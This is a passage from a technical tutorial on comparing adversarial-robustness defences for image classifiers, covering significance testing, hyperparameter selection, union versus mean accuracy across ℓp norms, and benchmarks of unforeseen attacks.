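Tables with many rows need a further precaution, which is to test all the models together first with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. Ten defences make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would be expected to find about two differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that with only two models, the analysis of variance gives the same answer as the paired t-test.

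### Separate the network from the training method

A paired comparison can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because repeating the training with a different random seed gives a different network. Only more training runs, not more test images, reduce the effect of this variation.

Jiang and Singh compared methods on CIFAR-10 using five runs each. RAMP had a union accuracy of 44.6 ± 0.6%, MAX 44.0 ± 0.7% and MSD 43.9 ± 0.8%. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations, the 95% margin for RAMP's lead over MAX is about 0.95 points, which is larger than the 0.6-point lead. RAMP may well be slightly better, but five runs aren't enough to show it.

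A paper therefore has to give the meaning of ± and the number of runs. Zhang and Wang report union accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 18.23 ± 0.67% for their method and 15.86 ± 0.38% for ERMC, but don't give the number of runs. If the ± values are standard deviations over three runs each, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, which is smaller than the lead of 2.37 points. *Generalist++* omits standard deviations because they are "negligible (< 0.5%)". That is fair for its larger gains, but not for differences of a few hundredths of a point.

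### Ask how the settings were chosen

Most defences have adjustable settings, called hyperparameters, and training produces a series of saved networks, called checkpoints. A researcher who tries several and reports the one with the best test score will overstate its accuracy, because the best score is partly due to luck. If five settings are equally good and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of five single runs will be about 0.7 points too high on average, which is as large as many of the gains in this literature.

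*S2O* gives enough detail to show how much a setting can matter. The method adds a penalty to the training loss, with a weight α that is normally 0.3 but is 0.1 for the main CIFAR-10 result against ℓ∞ attacks. A separate table gives test accuracies for several values of α, three of which are shown here alongside results for ordinary adversarial training.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
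| Without the penalty | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| α = 0.05 | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 54.24% | 46.5% |

The main result uses the value that gave the highest PGD accuracy on the test images. With the usual value, the gain under PGD falls from 2.34 points to 1.47, and under AutoAttack the network is slightly less accurate than without the penalty.

RAMP has a similar weight, λ. Jiang and Singh chose λ = 2 for training from scratch after comparing the clean and union accuracies of several values. But the 44.6% union accuracy in their abstract comes from λ = 5. With λ = 2, union accuracy was 44.0%, the same as for MAX, though clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. They used the last checkpoint of every training run, which avoided the problem of choosing a lucky one.

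In robust mode connectivity, Wang and colleagues chose a network from the curve based on its lowest single-norm accuracy, then reported that same accuracy, 46.21%, as the result. They don't describe using separate images to make the choice.

Zhang and Wang also choose networks from a curve, but they do so by accuracy on validation images. They don't seem to have chosen their other settings for the best score either. They kept three specialised layers in the main table, although five gave a higher union accuracy on CIFAR-100 (19.45% against 18.23%), because training with more layers needed more computing resources.

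A researcher can avoid the problem by setting aside part of the training images, using them to choose all settings and checkpoints, and evaluating on the test set only once, at the end.

### A model table

The figures below are invented. They show CIFAR-10 results on all 10,000 test images, as means and standard deviations over five training runs, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Mean over norms | Union |
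|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAX, retrained | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 45.6 ± 0.6 | 66.1 ± 0.5 | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 53.5 ± 0.4 | 44.1 ± 0.6 |
| New defence | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.4 | 50.1 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 0.4 | 45.8 ± 0.5 |
| Gain over MAX, with 95% margin | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 0.8 |

All the networks have the same architecture, and all the robust accuracies, including the union, are measured with the same attacks. The margins in the last row account for variation between training runs but not for variation due to the choice of test images.

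The paper should state beside the table:

- how it calculates each column, especially the union
- the attacks, with their versions and settings, and the pixel scale for the budgets
- how many test images it used and, for a subset, which ones
- the number of training runs, and whether ± means a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% margin
- the architecture, any extra training data, and how many networks process each image
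- which rows come from other papers
- which images it used to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, and how many settings it tried

For every image, it should also release the image's number in the test set, whether the network classified it correctly without an attack, and whether the network still did so under the attacks in each norm. For one network and 10,000 images, these yes-or-no results take up about five kilobytes. With them, anyone can recalculate the union accuracy, update it with the results of a stronger attack, or run a paired comparison with a new defence.

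## How the choice of metric changes which defence ranks first

When researchers train one network against several norms, their choice of what the training should minimise affects which columns of the results table the network ranks first in.

### What each training method minimises

Tramèr and Boneh derived two training methods, AVG and MAX, from the error rates behind the mean over norms and the union. AVG minimises the sum of the losses under all the attacks and is meant to improve the mean, while MAX trains only on the attack with the highest loss and is meant to improve the union. If the attacks on one image give losses of 0.4 in ℓ∞, 0.3 in ℓ2 and 2.0 in ℓ1, MAX adjusts the weights for the ℓ1 attack alone, while AVG also adjusts them for the other two, which the network already handles fairly well. MSD is also meant to improve the union, but it chooses the norm at every step of the attack.

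Cheaper methods run only one attack per batch of images. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2021, draws ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ at random. E-AT draws only ℓ1 or ℓ∞. When E-AT fine-tunes a network that is already robust in one norm, it draws norm p with probability

error_p / (error_1 + error_∞)

where each error is a running average of the recent training error under that attack. With errors of 60% in ℓ1 and 40% in ℓ∞, it uses the ℓ1 attack on 60% of the batches. Croce and Hein chose this rule because the worst norm has the most influence on the union. They also timed one epoch of each method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

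| Training | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 151 |
| E-AT | 160 |
| SAT | 161 |
| MSD | 306 |
| MAX | 466 |
| AVG | 479 |

RAMP tries to make the same images survive in both norms. Jiang and Singh had noticed that one epoch of ℓ1 training removed much of an ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ∞ robustness. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, their loss is

L = L_max + λ × (average of KL(p_∞ ‖ p_1) over the images still correct under the ℓ∞ attack)

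L_max is the MAX loss over ℓ1 and ℓ∞. p_∞ and p_1 are the network's label probabilities under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when these probabilities match. The second term, called logit pairing, pulls the answer under the ℓ1 attack towards the correct answer under the ℓ∞ attack.

RAMP's other part, gradient projection, is meant to preserve clean accuracy when training a network from scratch:

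1. In each epoch, train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images.
2. For each layer, compare the weight changes g_n (clean) and g_a (attacked).
3. If the cosine of the angle between them is positive, multiply g_n by that cosine and keep the result. Otherwise, discard g_n for that layer.
4. Update the weights by half of what is left of g_n plus half of g_a.

In a test with ℓ∞ attacks only, gradient projection raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

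Two further methods look for good networks on a path between trained ones. In efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC), Wang, Li and Hero train a network against ℓ∞ attacks and retrain a copy against ℓ1 attacks for ten epochs. They connect the two sets of weights, θ1 and θ2, by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ1 + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² θ2, for t from 0 to 1

Halfway along the path, each of the network's weights is the sum of a quarter of its value at each end and half its value at the bend point θ. Training changes only θ. Each training step picks a random position t on the path for the batch and attacks the network at that position with MSD over ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

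Robust CurveMoE, by Zhang and Wang, takes four networks from such a curve, one each with the best clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracy on validation images. It combines them in a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions. In the main experiments, three layers have four versions each, and a small router at each of these layers picks one version for each image. All other layers have a single version, which every image uses.

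### What can change a ranking

If two columns summarise the same image-by-image results but rank two defences differently, the metric is the cause. More test images or stronger attacks won't necessarily remove the disagreement, because the defences have different strengths. If two attacks search the same set of perturbations and rank the defences differently, at least one attack has missed adversarial examples. If the lead in either column is within the margin of error, the reversal may be due to chance. Comparisons across papers are harder because different researchers train the same method differently.

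### Different leaders in one table

The table shows Maini and colleagues' 2020 results on CIFAR-10. The mean is computed from the other columns, and bold marks the highest figure in each column.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ (0.03) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Mean over norms | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | **50.7%** | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | **90.2%** | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
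| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | **65.0%** | **54.0%** | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | **55.1%** | **47.0%** |

Four of the six networks lead at least one column, so a paper could present any of these four as the best by choosing which column to emphasise. The most misleading choice would be ℓ∞ accuracy, because the network that leads that column classifies only 15.6% of the images correctly under all attacks.

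AVG is 0.7 points more accurate than MSD under ℓ2 attacks and 1.0 point more accurate under ℓ1 attacks, but 6.4 points less accurate on the union. Its ℓ1 lead amounts to ten of the 1,000 test images. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two networks had disagreed on no more than 26 images under ℓ1 attacks, which is very unlikely for networks trained so differently. MSD's lead on the union would be significant even if the two networks had never been right on the same image, because the 95% margin of error would then be 5.8 points. That margin accounts for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

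The ℓ1-trained network does badly even against ℓ1 attacks. It resisted the ℓ1 PGD attack reasonably well, but gradient-free attacks broke it. ℓ1 training can work better than this. A network that Croce and Hein trained against ℓ1 attacks in 2022 scored 59.5% in ℓ1 and had the highest union accuracy of their three single-norm networks.

### The mean against the union

Croce and Hein's own comparison, again on CIFAR-10, gives the clearest example of defences changing places when ranked by union accuracy instead of mean accuracy. It uses budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

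| Training | Mean over norms | Union | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 38.0% | 6.3% | 84.0% | **48.1%** | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 40.5% | 20.9% | **88.9%** | 27.3% | **68.7%** | 25.3% |
| ℓ1 only | 48.8% | 22.1% | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | **59.5%** |
| SAT | **54.2%** | 40.4% | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| AVG | 53.8% | 40.1% | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% |
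| MAX | 53.4% | **44.0%** | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
| MSD | 53.4% | 43.9% | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% |
| E-AT | **54.2%** | 42.4% | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% |

SAT beats MAX by 0.8 points on mean accuracy but loses by 3.6 on union accuracy. It scores 5.4 points higher than MAX in ℓ1 and 2.0 higher in ℓ2, but 5.0 lower in ℓ∞. In the mean, the gains outweigh the loss. But union accuracy can't exceed accuracy in the hardest norm, which is ℓ∞ for both networks. SAT's loss there limits its union accuracy to 40.7%, and most of the images it gains in the other norms don't raise the union because they fail under ℓ∞ attacks.

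The gap in union accuracy is much larger than the variation between runs would explain. Jiang and Singh, who reprint these results, give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each union accuracy. Their caption says five runs, but Croce and Hein, who did the training, say three. With three runs, the 95% margin on the gap is about 1.6 points. Neither paper reports how much the mean varied between runs. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning tests, its spread was 0.2 to 0.4 points. A similar spread here would give a margin of about 0.5 to 0.9 points, so SAT's lead on the mean may or may not be real.

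RAMP also ranks higher on union accuracy than on mean accuracy. With λ = 5, its union accuracy is 44.6%, higher than that of any network in the table, but its mean is about 53.4%, level with MAX and MSD and below SAT, AVG and E-AT.

In the fine-tuning tests, Croce and Hein started from an ℓ∞-trained network and ran each method for three epochs, with five random seeds. E-AT led MSD on the mean, 53.7% to 53.0%, and MSD led E-AT on the union, 42.6% to 42.2%. Only the gap on the mean is larger than its margin of error, so the results favour E-AT on the mean but don't show that the ranking reverses on the union. E-AT also took about half as long as MSD.

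A network can rank first by ℓ∞ accuracy and still have low union accuracy. Croce and Hein took a larger network, the ℓ∞-trained one of Gowal and colleagues with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy (65.6%), and fine-tuned it with E-AT for three epochs. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points, while its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. The original network would therefore rank above the fine-tuned one by ℓ∞ accuracy but below it by union accuracy.

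#### A reversal that is probably noise

Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 networks against both ℓ∞ attacks and attacks that rotate or shift the image. MAX had higher union accuracy than AVG (65.7% to 65.2%) but lower mean accuracy (72.4% to 73.0%). You would expect this pattern from the two training losses, but the union gap is five images out of 1,000, and both gaps are within sampling error.

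Their other three experiments don't support the prediction. AVG was trained for the mean, but its mean accuracy was lower in all three: 62.5% against 64.1% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, 63.0% against 63.4% for three norms on MNIST, and 87.3% against 87.6% for ℓ∞ and rotation on MNIST. Training loss is only a stand-in for error on new images, so readers can't infer which method scores highest on a metric from what each method minimises.

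#### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100

Zhang and Wang compared Robust CurveMoE with ERMC and MSD in 2026. The means are again computed from the other columns.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Mean over norms | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 23.88% | 15.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 25.21% | 15.21% |
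| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | **58.34%** | **19.71%** | **36.48%** | **28.40%** | **28.20%** | **18.23%** |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 44.44% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 50.03% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | **73.58%** | **41.96%** | **54.34%** | **67.62%** | **54.64%** | **39.65%** |

MSD and ERMC, the two older methods, swap ranks on both datasets when the metric changes from the mean to the union. On ImageNet-100, MSD leads by 5.6 points on the mean because it is almost 20 points better in ℓ1. But ERMC is better in ℓ∞, the hardest norm for both, and leads by 1.7 points on the union. On CIFAR-100, MSD leads on the mean and, by 0.2 points, on the lowest single-norm accuracy, while ERMC leads by only 0.65 points on the union. If the standard deviations that Zhang and Wang report come from three runs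 each, ERMC's lead on CIFAR-100 is within the margin of error. The change of metric probably explains the reversal on ImageNet-100, but the union scores on CIFAR-100 are too close to rank the two methods.

Robust CurveMoE leads every column on both datasets, so no weighting of clean accuracy and the three single-norm accuracies can put another method in the table first. Only a different attack or another training run could do that.

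### A better union with the same single-norm accuracies

A defence can also improve union accuracy without much change in any other column. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the Gowal network with both E-AT and RAMP, and tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Mean over norms | Union | Gap below the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 89.6% | 54.4% | **76.7%** | **58.0%** | **63.0%** | 51.6% | 2.8 points |
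| RAMP | **90.6%** | **54.7%** | 74.6% | 57.9% | 62.4% | **53.3%** | **1.4 points** |

E-AT and RAMP have almost the same ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies, and E-AT has higher ℓ2 and mean accuracy. RAMP still leads by 1.7 points on union accuracy, because more of the images it classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attacks are also classified correctly under the other attacks. Logit pairing was designed to achieve this. The gap between the lowest single-norm accuracy and the union accuracy was smaller for RAMP on all five CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and Singh fine-tuned, so the smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

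On ImageNet with a small XCiT transformer, E-AT was more accurate than RAMP on clean images (68.4% to 66.0%), in ℓ∞ (38.1% to 35.7%) and in ℓ2 (51.8% to 50.2%). RAMP was better in ℓ1 (30.0% to 23.8%), the hardest norm at these budgets, so it also led on the union (29.1% to 23.4%). E-AT would still rank first if the methods were compared by the number of metrics on which each leads.

### Reversals caused by the attack

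Wang, Li and Hero report both union accuracy over PGD attacks and accuracy under the MSD attack. Whether averaging three networks from the curve (ERMC-3) is better than using one (ERMC-1) depends on which measure is used.

| Measure | ERMC-1 | ERMC-3 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union over PGD attacks | 41.94% | 45.27% | ERMC-3 by 3.33 points |
| MSD attack | 44.88% | 43.31% | ERMC-1 by 1.57 points |
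| Mean over norms, PGD | 47.45% | 49.70% | ERMC-3 by 2.25 points |
| Mean over norms, AutoAttack | 44.91% | 44.94% | ERMC-3 by 0.03 points |

The last two rows use the same metric, so the change between them must come from the attack. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered ERMC-3's accuracy by 6.4 points in ℓ∞ and 6.8 in ℓ2, and ERMC-5's by 6.1 and 6.7, but lowered ERMC-1's by only 1.7 and 2.9. PGD is evidently a poorer test of the averaged networks than of the single one. ERMC-5 still had the highest accuracy in every robust column, but not the highest clean accuracy.

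Neither the PGD union nor the MSD accuracy settles whether ERMC-1 or ERMC-3 is more robust, because both are only upper limits.

A more serious case concerns Robust CurveMoE. Zhang and Wang tested the risk, mentioned earlier, that an attacker steers images to the wrong expert. Their ℓ∞ attack tries to make the routers pick the ℓ1 expert and to make that expert fail. They varied a tolerance setting, which limits how far an expert's worst accuracy over the norms may fall below the best on the curve. These are the results on ImageNet-100:

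| Tolerance | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, AutoAttack | ℓ1, AutoAttack | Attack on the ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 73.58% | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | **38.18%** |
| 10 points | **73.84%** | **47.53%** | **54.91%** | **69.29%** | 15.67% |

The looser setting wins every standard column and loses the last one by 22.5 points. Zhang and Wang sensibly chose the stricter setting.

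The same test also casts doubt on Robust CurveMoE's lead on CIFAR-100. With the stricter setting, accuracy under the attack on the ℓ1 expert was 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under AutoAttack for ℓ∞. Zhang and Wang don't say whether the 14.58% describes the whole network or only the targeted expert. If it describes the whole network at the usual budget of 8/255, the method's true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the measured unions of ERMC (15.86%) and MSD (15.21%). On ImageNet-100 the corresponding limit is 38.18%, still slightly above ERMC's 37.52%. Including this attack in the union would show whether Robust CurveMoE keeps its lead.

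### Rankings that change between papers

MSD led MAX on the union by 12.1 points in the 2020 results of Maini and colleagues, but MAX led by 0.1 points in Croce and Hein's comparison. The two comparisons used nearly the same budgets, so most of MSD's original lead probably came from how well each group had trained MAX. Maini and colleagues had already found MAX hard to tune on MNIST. In their results, MAX still led AVG on MNIST, 42.1% to 34.9%, but AVG led on CIFAR-10, 40.6% to 34.9%.

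MSD and E-AT also swap ranks. Croce and Hein measured union accuracies of 43.9% for MSD and 42.4% for E-AT, while Wang, Li and Hero measured 38.35% for MSD and 41.08% for E-AT. The difference is mainly in ℓ∞, where Wang, Li and Hero's MSD network scored only 40.14% under PGD. Their larger ℓ2 budget can't easily explain the swap, because it should hurt E-AT more, which doesn't train on ℓ2 attacks.

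On ImageNet, whether RAMP or E-AT ranks first for a ResNet-50 depends on which paper's E-AT figure is used. Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 20.9% for RAMP and 17.8% for E-AT. Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for E-AT with the same starting network and budgets, which would put E-AT first. However, Croce and Hein used two versions of APGD instead of the full AutoAttack, so their figure may be slightly too high. Comparing figures from the same paper is fairer, but RAMP's lead is worth checking because Jiang and Singh's figure for E-AT is below the published one.

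### Weights as a hidden choice

A benchmark's average over many attacks depends on the weight given to each one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks against 21 attacks. Three are the usual ℓp attacks, and the other 18, which they call semantic, include fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression.

Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. CAS picks one attack in each training step. It is more likely to pick an attack if training on it has recently reduced the loss on that attack and on others. It also gives rarely used attacks a bonus so that none is neglected.

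For CIFAR-10, each ℓp attack has a weight of 6 and each semantic attack has a weight of 1, so the two groups count equally. The PCGrad baseline computes all 21 gradients at every step and removes the parts that conflict. "Fixed order" cycles through the attacks.

| Training | Clean | Mean of ℓp attacks | Mean of semantic attacks | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 83.56% | 52.86% | 50.14% | 51.50% |
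| SAT | 84.62% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 51.41% |
| AVG | 84.56% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 51.46% |
| Fixed order | 82.92% | **53.95%** | 48.51% | 51.23% |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 53.78% | 50.36% | **52.07%** |
| CAS | **85.26%** | 52.91% | **50.67%** | 51.79% |

The fixed order ranks first on the ℓp attacks and last on the weighted average. It leads CAS by 1.04 points in the first column and trails it by 0.56 in the last. Both gaps are larger than the margin of error over five runs, so the metric causes this reversal. PCGrad leads CAS by 0.28 points on the weighted average, which is within the margin.

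On these figures, CAS ranks first if the ℓp attacks together get less than about 26% of the total weight, PCGrad if they get between about 26% and 92%, and the fixed order if they get more. Weighting all 21 attacks equally would give the ℓp attacks 14% and put CAS first. Wang, Wei and colleagues state their weights and reasons, so readers can redo the calculation. They don't report union accuracy, so readers can't tell from the table which network would do best against an attacker who chooses among the attacks. Training time may matter more than any of these gaps, since PCGrad took about 20 times as long to train as CAS.

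### Which figure should decide

When an attacker can try several norms, as in most security applications, union accuracy should determine the ranking. It should be measured with the strongest available attacks, including any that target a special part of the defence. If union accuracy isn't reported, a defence's lowest single-norm accuracy can rule it out, but a small lead on that metric isn't a good reason to choose it.

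When the classifier's weaknesses don't influence which disturbances occur, the ranking should be based on mean accuracy over the norms, weighted by how often each type of disturbance is expected. Accuracy under a single norm is enough when the claim is only about that norm.

Clean accuracy matters more as attacks become rarer. The table applies the earlier formula for expected accuracy to Croce and Hein's multi-norm comparison, using union accuracy as the robust accuracy. It adds an undefended network that scores 95% on clean images and 0% under attack. The last column assumes that a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

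| Best choice | Share of attacked images, equal harm | Share of attacked images, tenfold harm |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | below 21% | below 2.5% |
| AVG | 21% to 48% | 2.5% to 8.4% |
| MSD | 48% to 88% | 8.4% to 41% |
| MAX | above 88% | above 41% |

The boundary between MSD and MAX comes from a 0.1-point difference in union accuracy, so in practice the two are equally good. The other boundaries show that the network with the best union accuracy isn't always the best one to deploy. Even an undefended network can be better where attacks are rare and do little extra harm.

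Mixed accuracy should decide only if the mixture matches the expected threat, such as slight rotation combined with pixel noise.

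## Attacks and budgets that the four figures leave out

A typical results table gives each network's accuracy under attacks in two or three norms, with one budget per norm. The network that ranks first may rank lower at a larger budget, or may fail when an attacker warps the image slightly instead of changing its pixel values.

### Accuracy as a curve

Accuracy falls as the budget grows, so each robust accuracy in a table is one point on a curve. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, argued that papers should show the whole curve. They tested 16 classifiers, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, with 15 attacks. The method for drawing the curve depends on the attack:

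- A minimum-norm attack, described earlier, gives the whole curve in one run, from the distance to the nearest adversarial example that it finds for each image.
- An attack with a fixed budget needs several runs. A binary search finds the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. With 20 possible budgets, this takes at most five runs per image.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an ensemble called ADP and a PGD-trained network both scored 56.0% under a one-step attack. With many small steps, ADP fell to 12.2% and the PGD-trained network to 48.3%.

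They found that the PGD-trained network overtook one trained with TRADES as the budget grew. TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255 and was still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255), but the PGD-trained network was ahead at 0.15 (about 38/255). That budget is nearly five times the usual one, so the result contradicts a claim that TRADES is more robust at every budget but doesn't affect a claim about 8/255.

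### A crossing in numbers

Suppose an attack finds these smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbations for ten images, in units of 1/255. A distance of 0 means the network misclassifies the unaltered image.

- Model A: 0, 3, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12
- Model B: 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 14, 15, 18, 20

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
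| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Model A leads by 30 points at 8/255 and trails by 40 at 12/255. Averaging doesn't settle which is better, because Model A has the larger median distance (9.5 against 6) but Model B has the larger mean distance, which equals the area under the curve (8.3 against 8.0).

Union accuracy can have a curve too, if all the budgets are scaled by the same factor s. An image's ratio in each norm is the size of its smallest successful perturbation divided by that norm's usual budget. Union accuracy at factor s is the share of images whose lowest ratio is above s. For example, the usual CIFAR budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. An image with smallest successful perturbations of 12/255, 0.7 and 9 has ratios of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.75, so it counts as correct only while s is below 0.75 and fails the usual test at s = 1.

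### Nine attacks at twenty strengths

MultiRobustBench, the 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, varies both the budget and the kind of attack. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths.

| Attack | What it changes |
|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Pixel values, with budgets up to 30, 2.5 and 0.1 |
| StAdv | The position of each pixel |
| Elastic | Pixel positions, in smooth warps |
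| ReColor | Colours, in similar ways for neighbouring pixels |
| JPEG, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions | The frequencies that a JPEG file stores |
| LPIPS | Pixel values, within a distance based on a trained network's features |

Each score is a competitiveness ratio, which is the defence's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. A network trained on all three norms with extra data had the highest average score, 67.76. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44.

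The worst-case score is a defence's lowest ratio over all the attacks and strengths, and the best defence scored only 3.30. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, it was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, while random guessing would be 10% accurate. The three defences with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on the average and had the lowest clean accuracies, about 72%. A single attack and strength determines the worst-case score, so a defence with a low score may still work at other strengths.

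Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. No defence averaged more than 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv. Dai and colleagues conclude in their slides on the benchmark that spatial attacks mostly determine the worst-case scores.

They also trained their own networks to see what affects the two scores:

| Change | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 or 101 layers instead of 18 or 34 | Generally lower | Generally lower |
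| A million synthetic training images | Higher | Depends on the training attack |
| More training epochs | Generally higher | Lower |

Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. The extra data left the worst-case score about the same after LPIPS or ℓ∞ training, lowered it after ℓ2 training, and raised it after training on all three norms. It made the LPIPS-trained networks more robust to the norm, LPIPS and JPEG attacks, but not to elastic attacks, and clearly less robust to StAdv and ReColor. A paper that reports only norm accuracies would therefore show the benefit but not the harm.

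More recent results have not improved on the best average score. In November 2026, Wang, Wei and colleagues reported average scores from 51.89 to 61.87 for four networks trained with CAS, their method for choosing among 21 attacks. CAS scored higher than the leaderboard entry for the same architecture on one network and lower on the other three, though on the largest network it used about a twelfth of the computation. They reported no worst-case scores. CAS also trains on elastic and JPEG attacks, so the scores don't measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

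### Attacks that training did not include

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a test of defences against unforeseen attacks. They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer doesn't know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. The test uses six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). The attacker designs the fog and snow to cause a mistake rather than adding them at random, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

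The score for one attack combines six sizes:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

The reference at each size is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training against that attack. Sizes with a high reference accuracy count for more in this score, whereas MultiRobustBench gives every strength the same weight. The unforeseen score is the mean over the six attacks.

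These are some of their results on ImageNet-100, with training budgets on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

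ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4 tripled the unforeseen score. Raising the budget to 16 added 17 points to the ℓ∞ score but took almost 5 off the unforeseen score. A researcher who tuned the budget for ℓ∞ robustness would therefore choose a network that does worse against unfamiliar attacks. The ℓ2-trained network has a lower ℓ∞ score than the one trained at budget 16, but its unforeseen score is 13 points higher.

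Attack size matters here too. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed under larger ones. For this reason, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), by Kang and the same colleagues, recommends testing a wide range of sizes. It also reports that training against elastic attacks can reduce robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

### Do norm results still matter?

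Kang and colleagues argue that accuracy against small norm perturbations matters less than the literature assumes, because real attackers don't limit themselves to these and keep changing their methods. They give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads.

Norm robustness can also conflict with other kinds of robustness, which gives critics a further argument. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a version of their toy problem, robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts are almost mutually exclusive. A shift of up to three pixels each way can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions resists the shift, but then has only the weak features to rely on under ℓ∞ noise.

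Norm tests are useful because small norm perturbations are among the changes that people overlook. A network that fails under them can't be robust to an attacker who may make any such change. Norm robustness is therefore necessary for this wider robustness, but passing the norm tests doesn't guarantee it.

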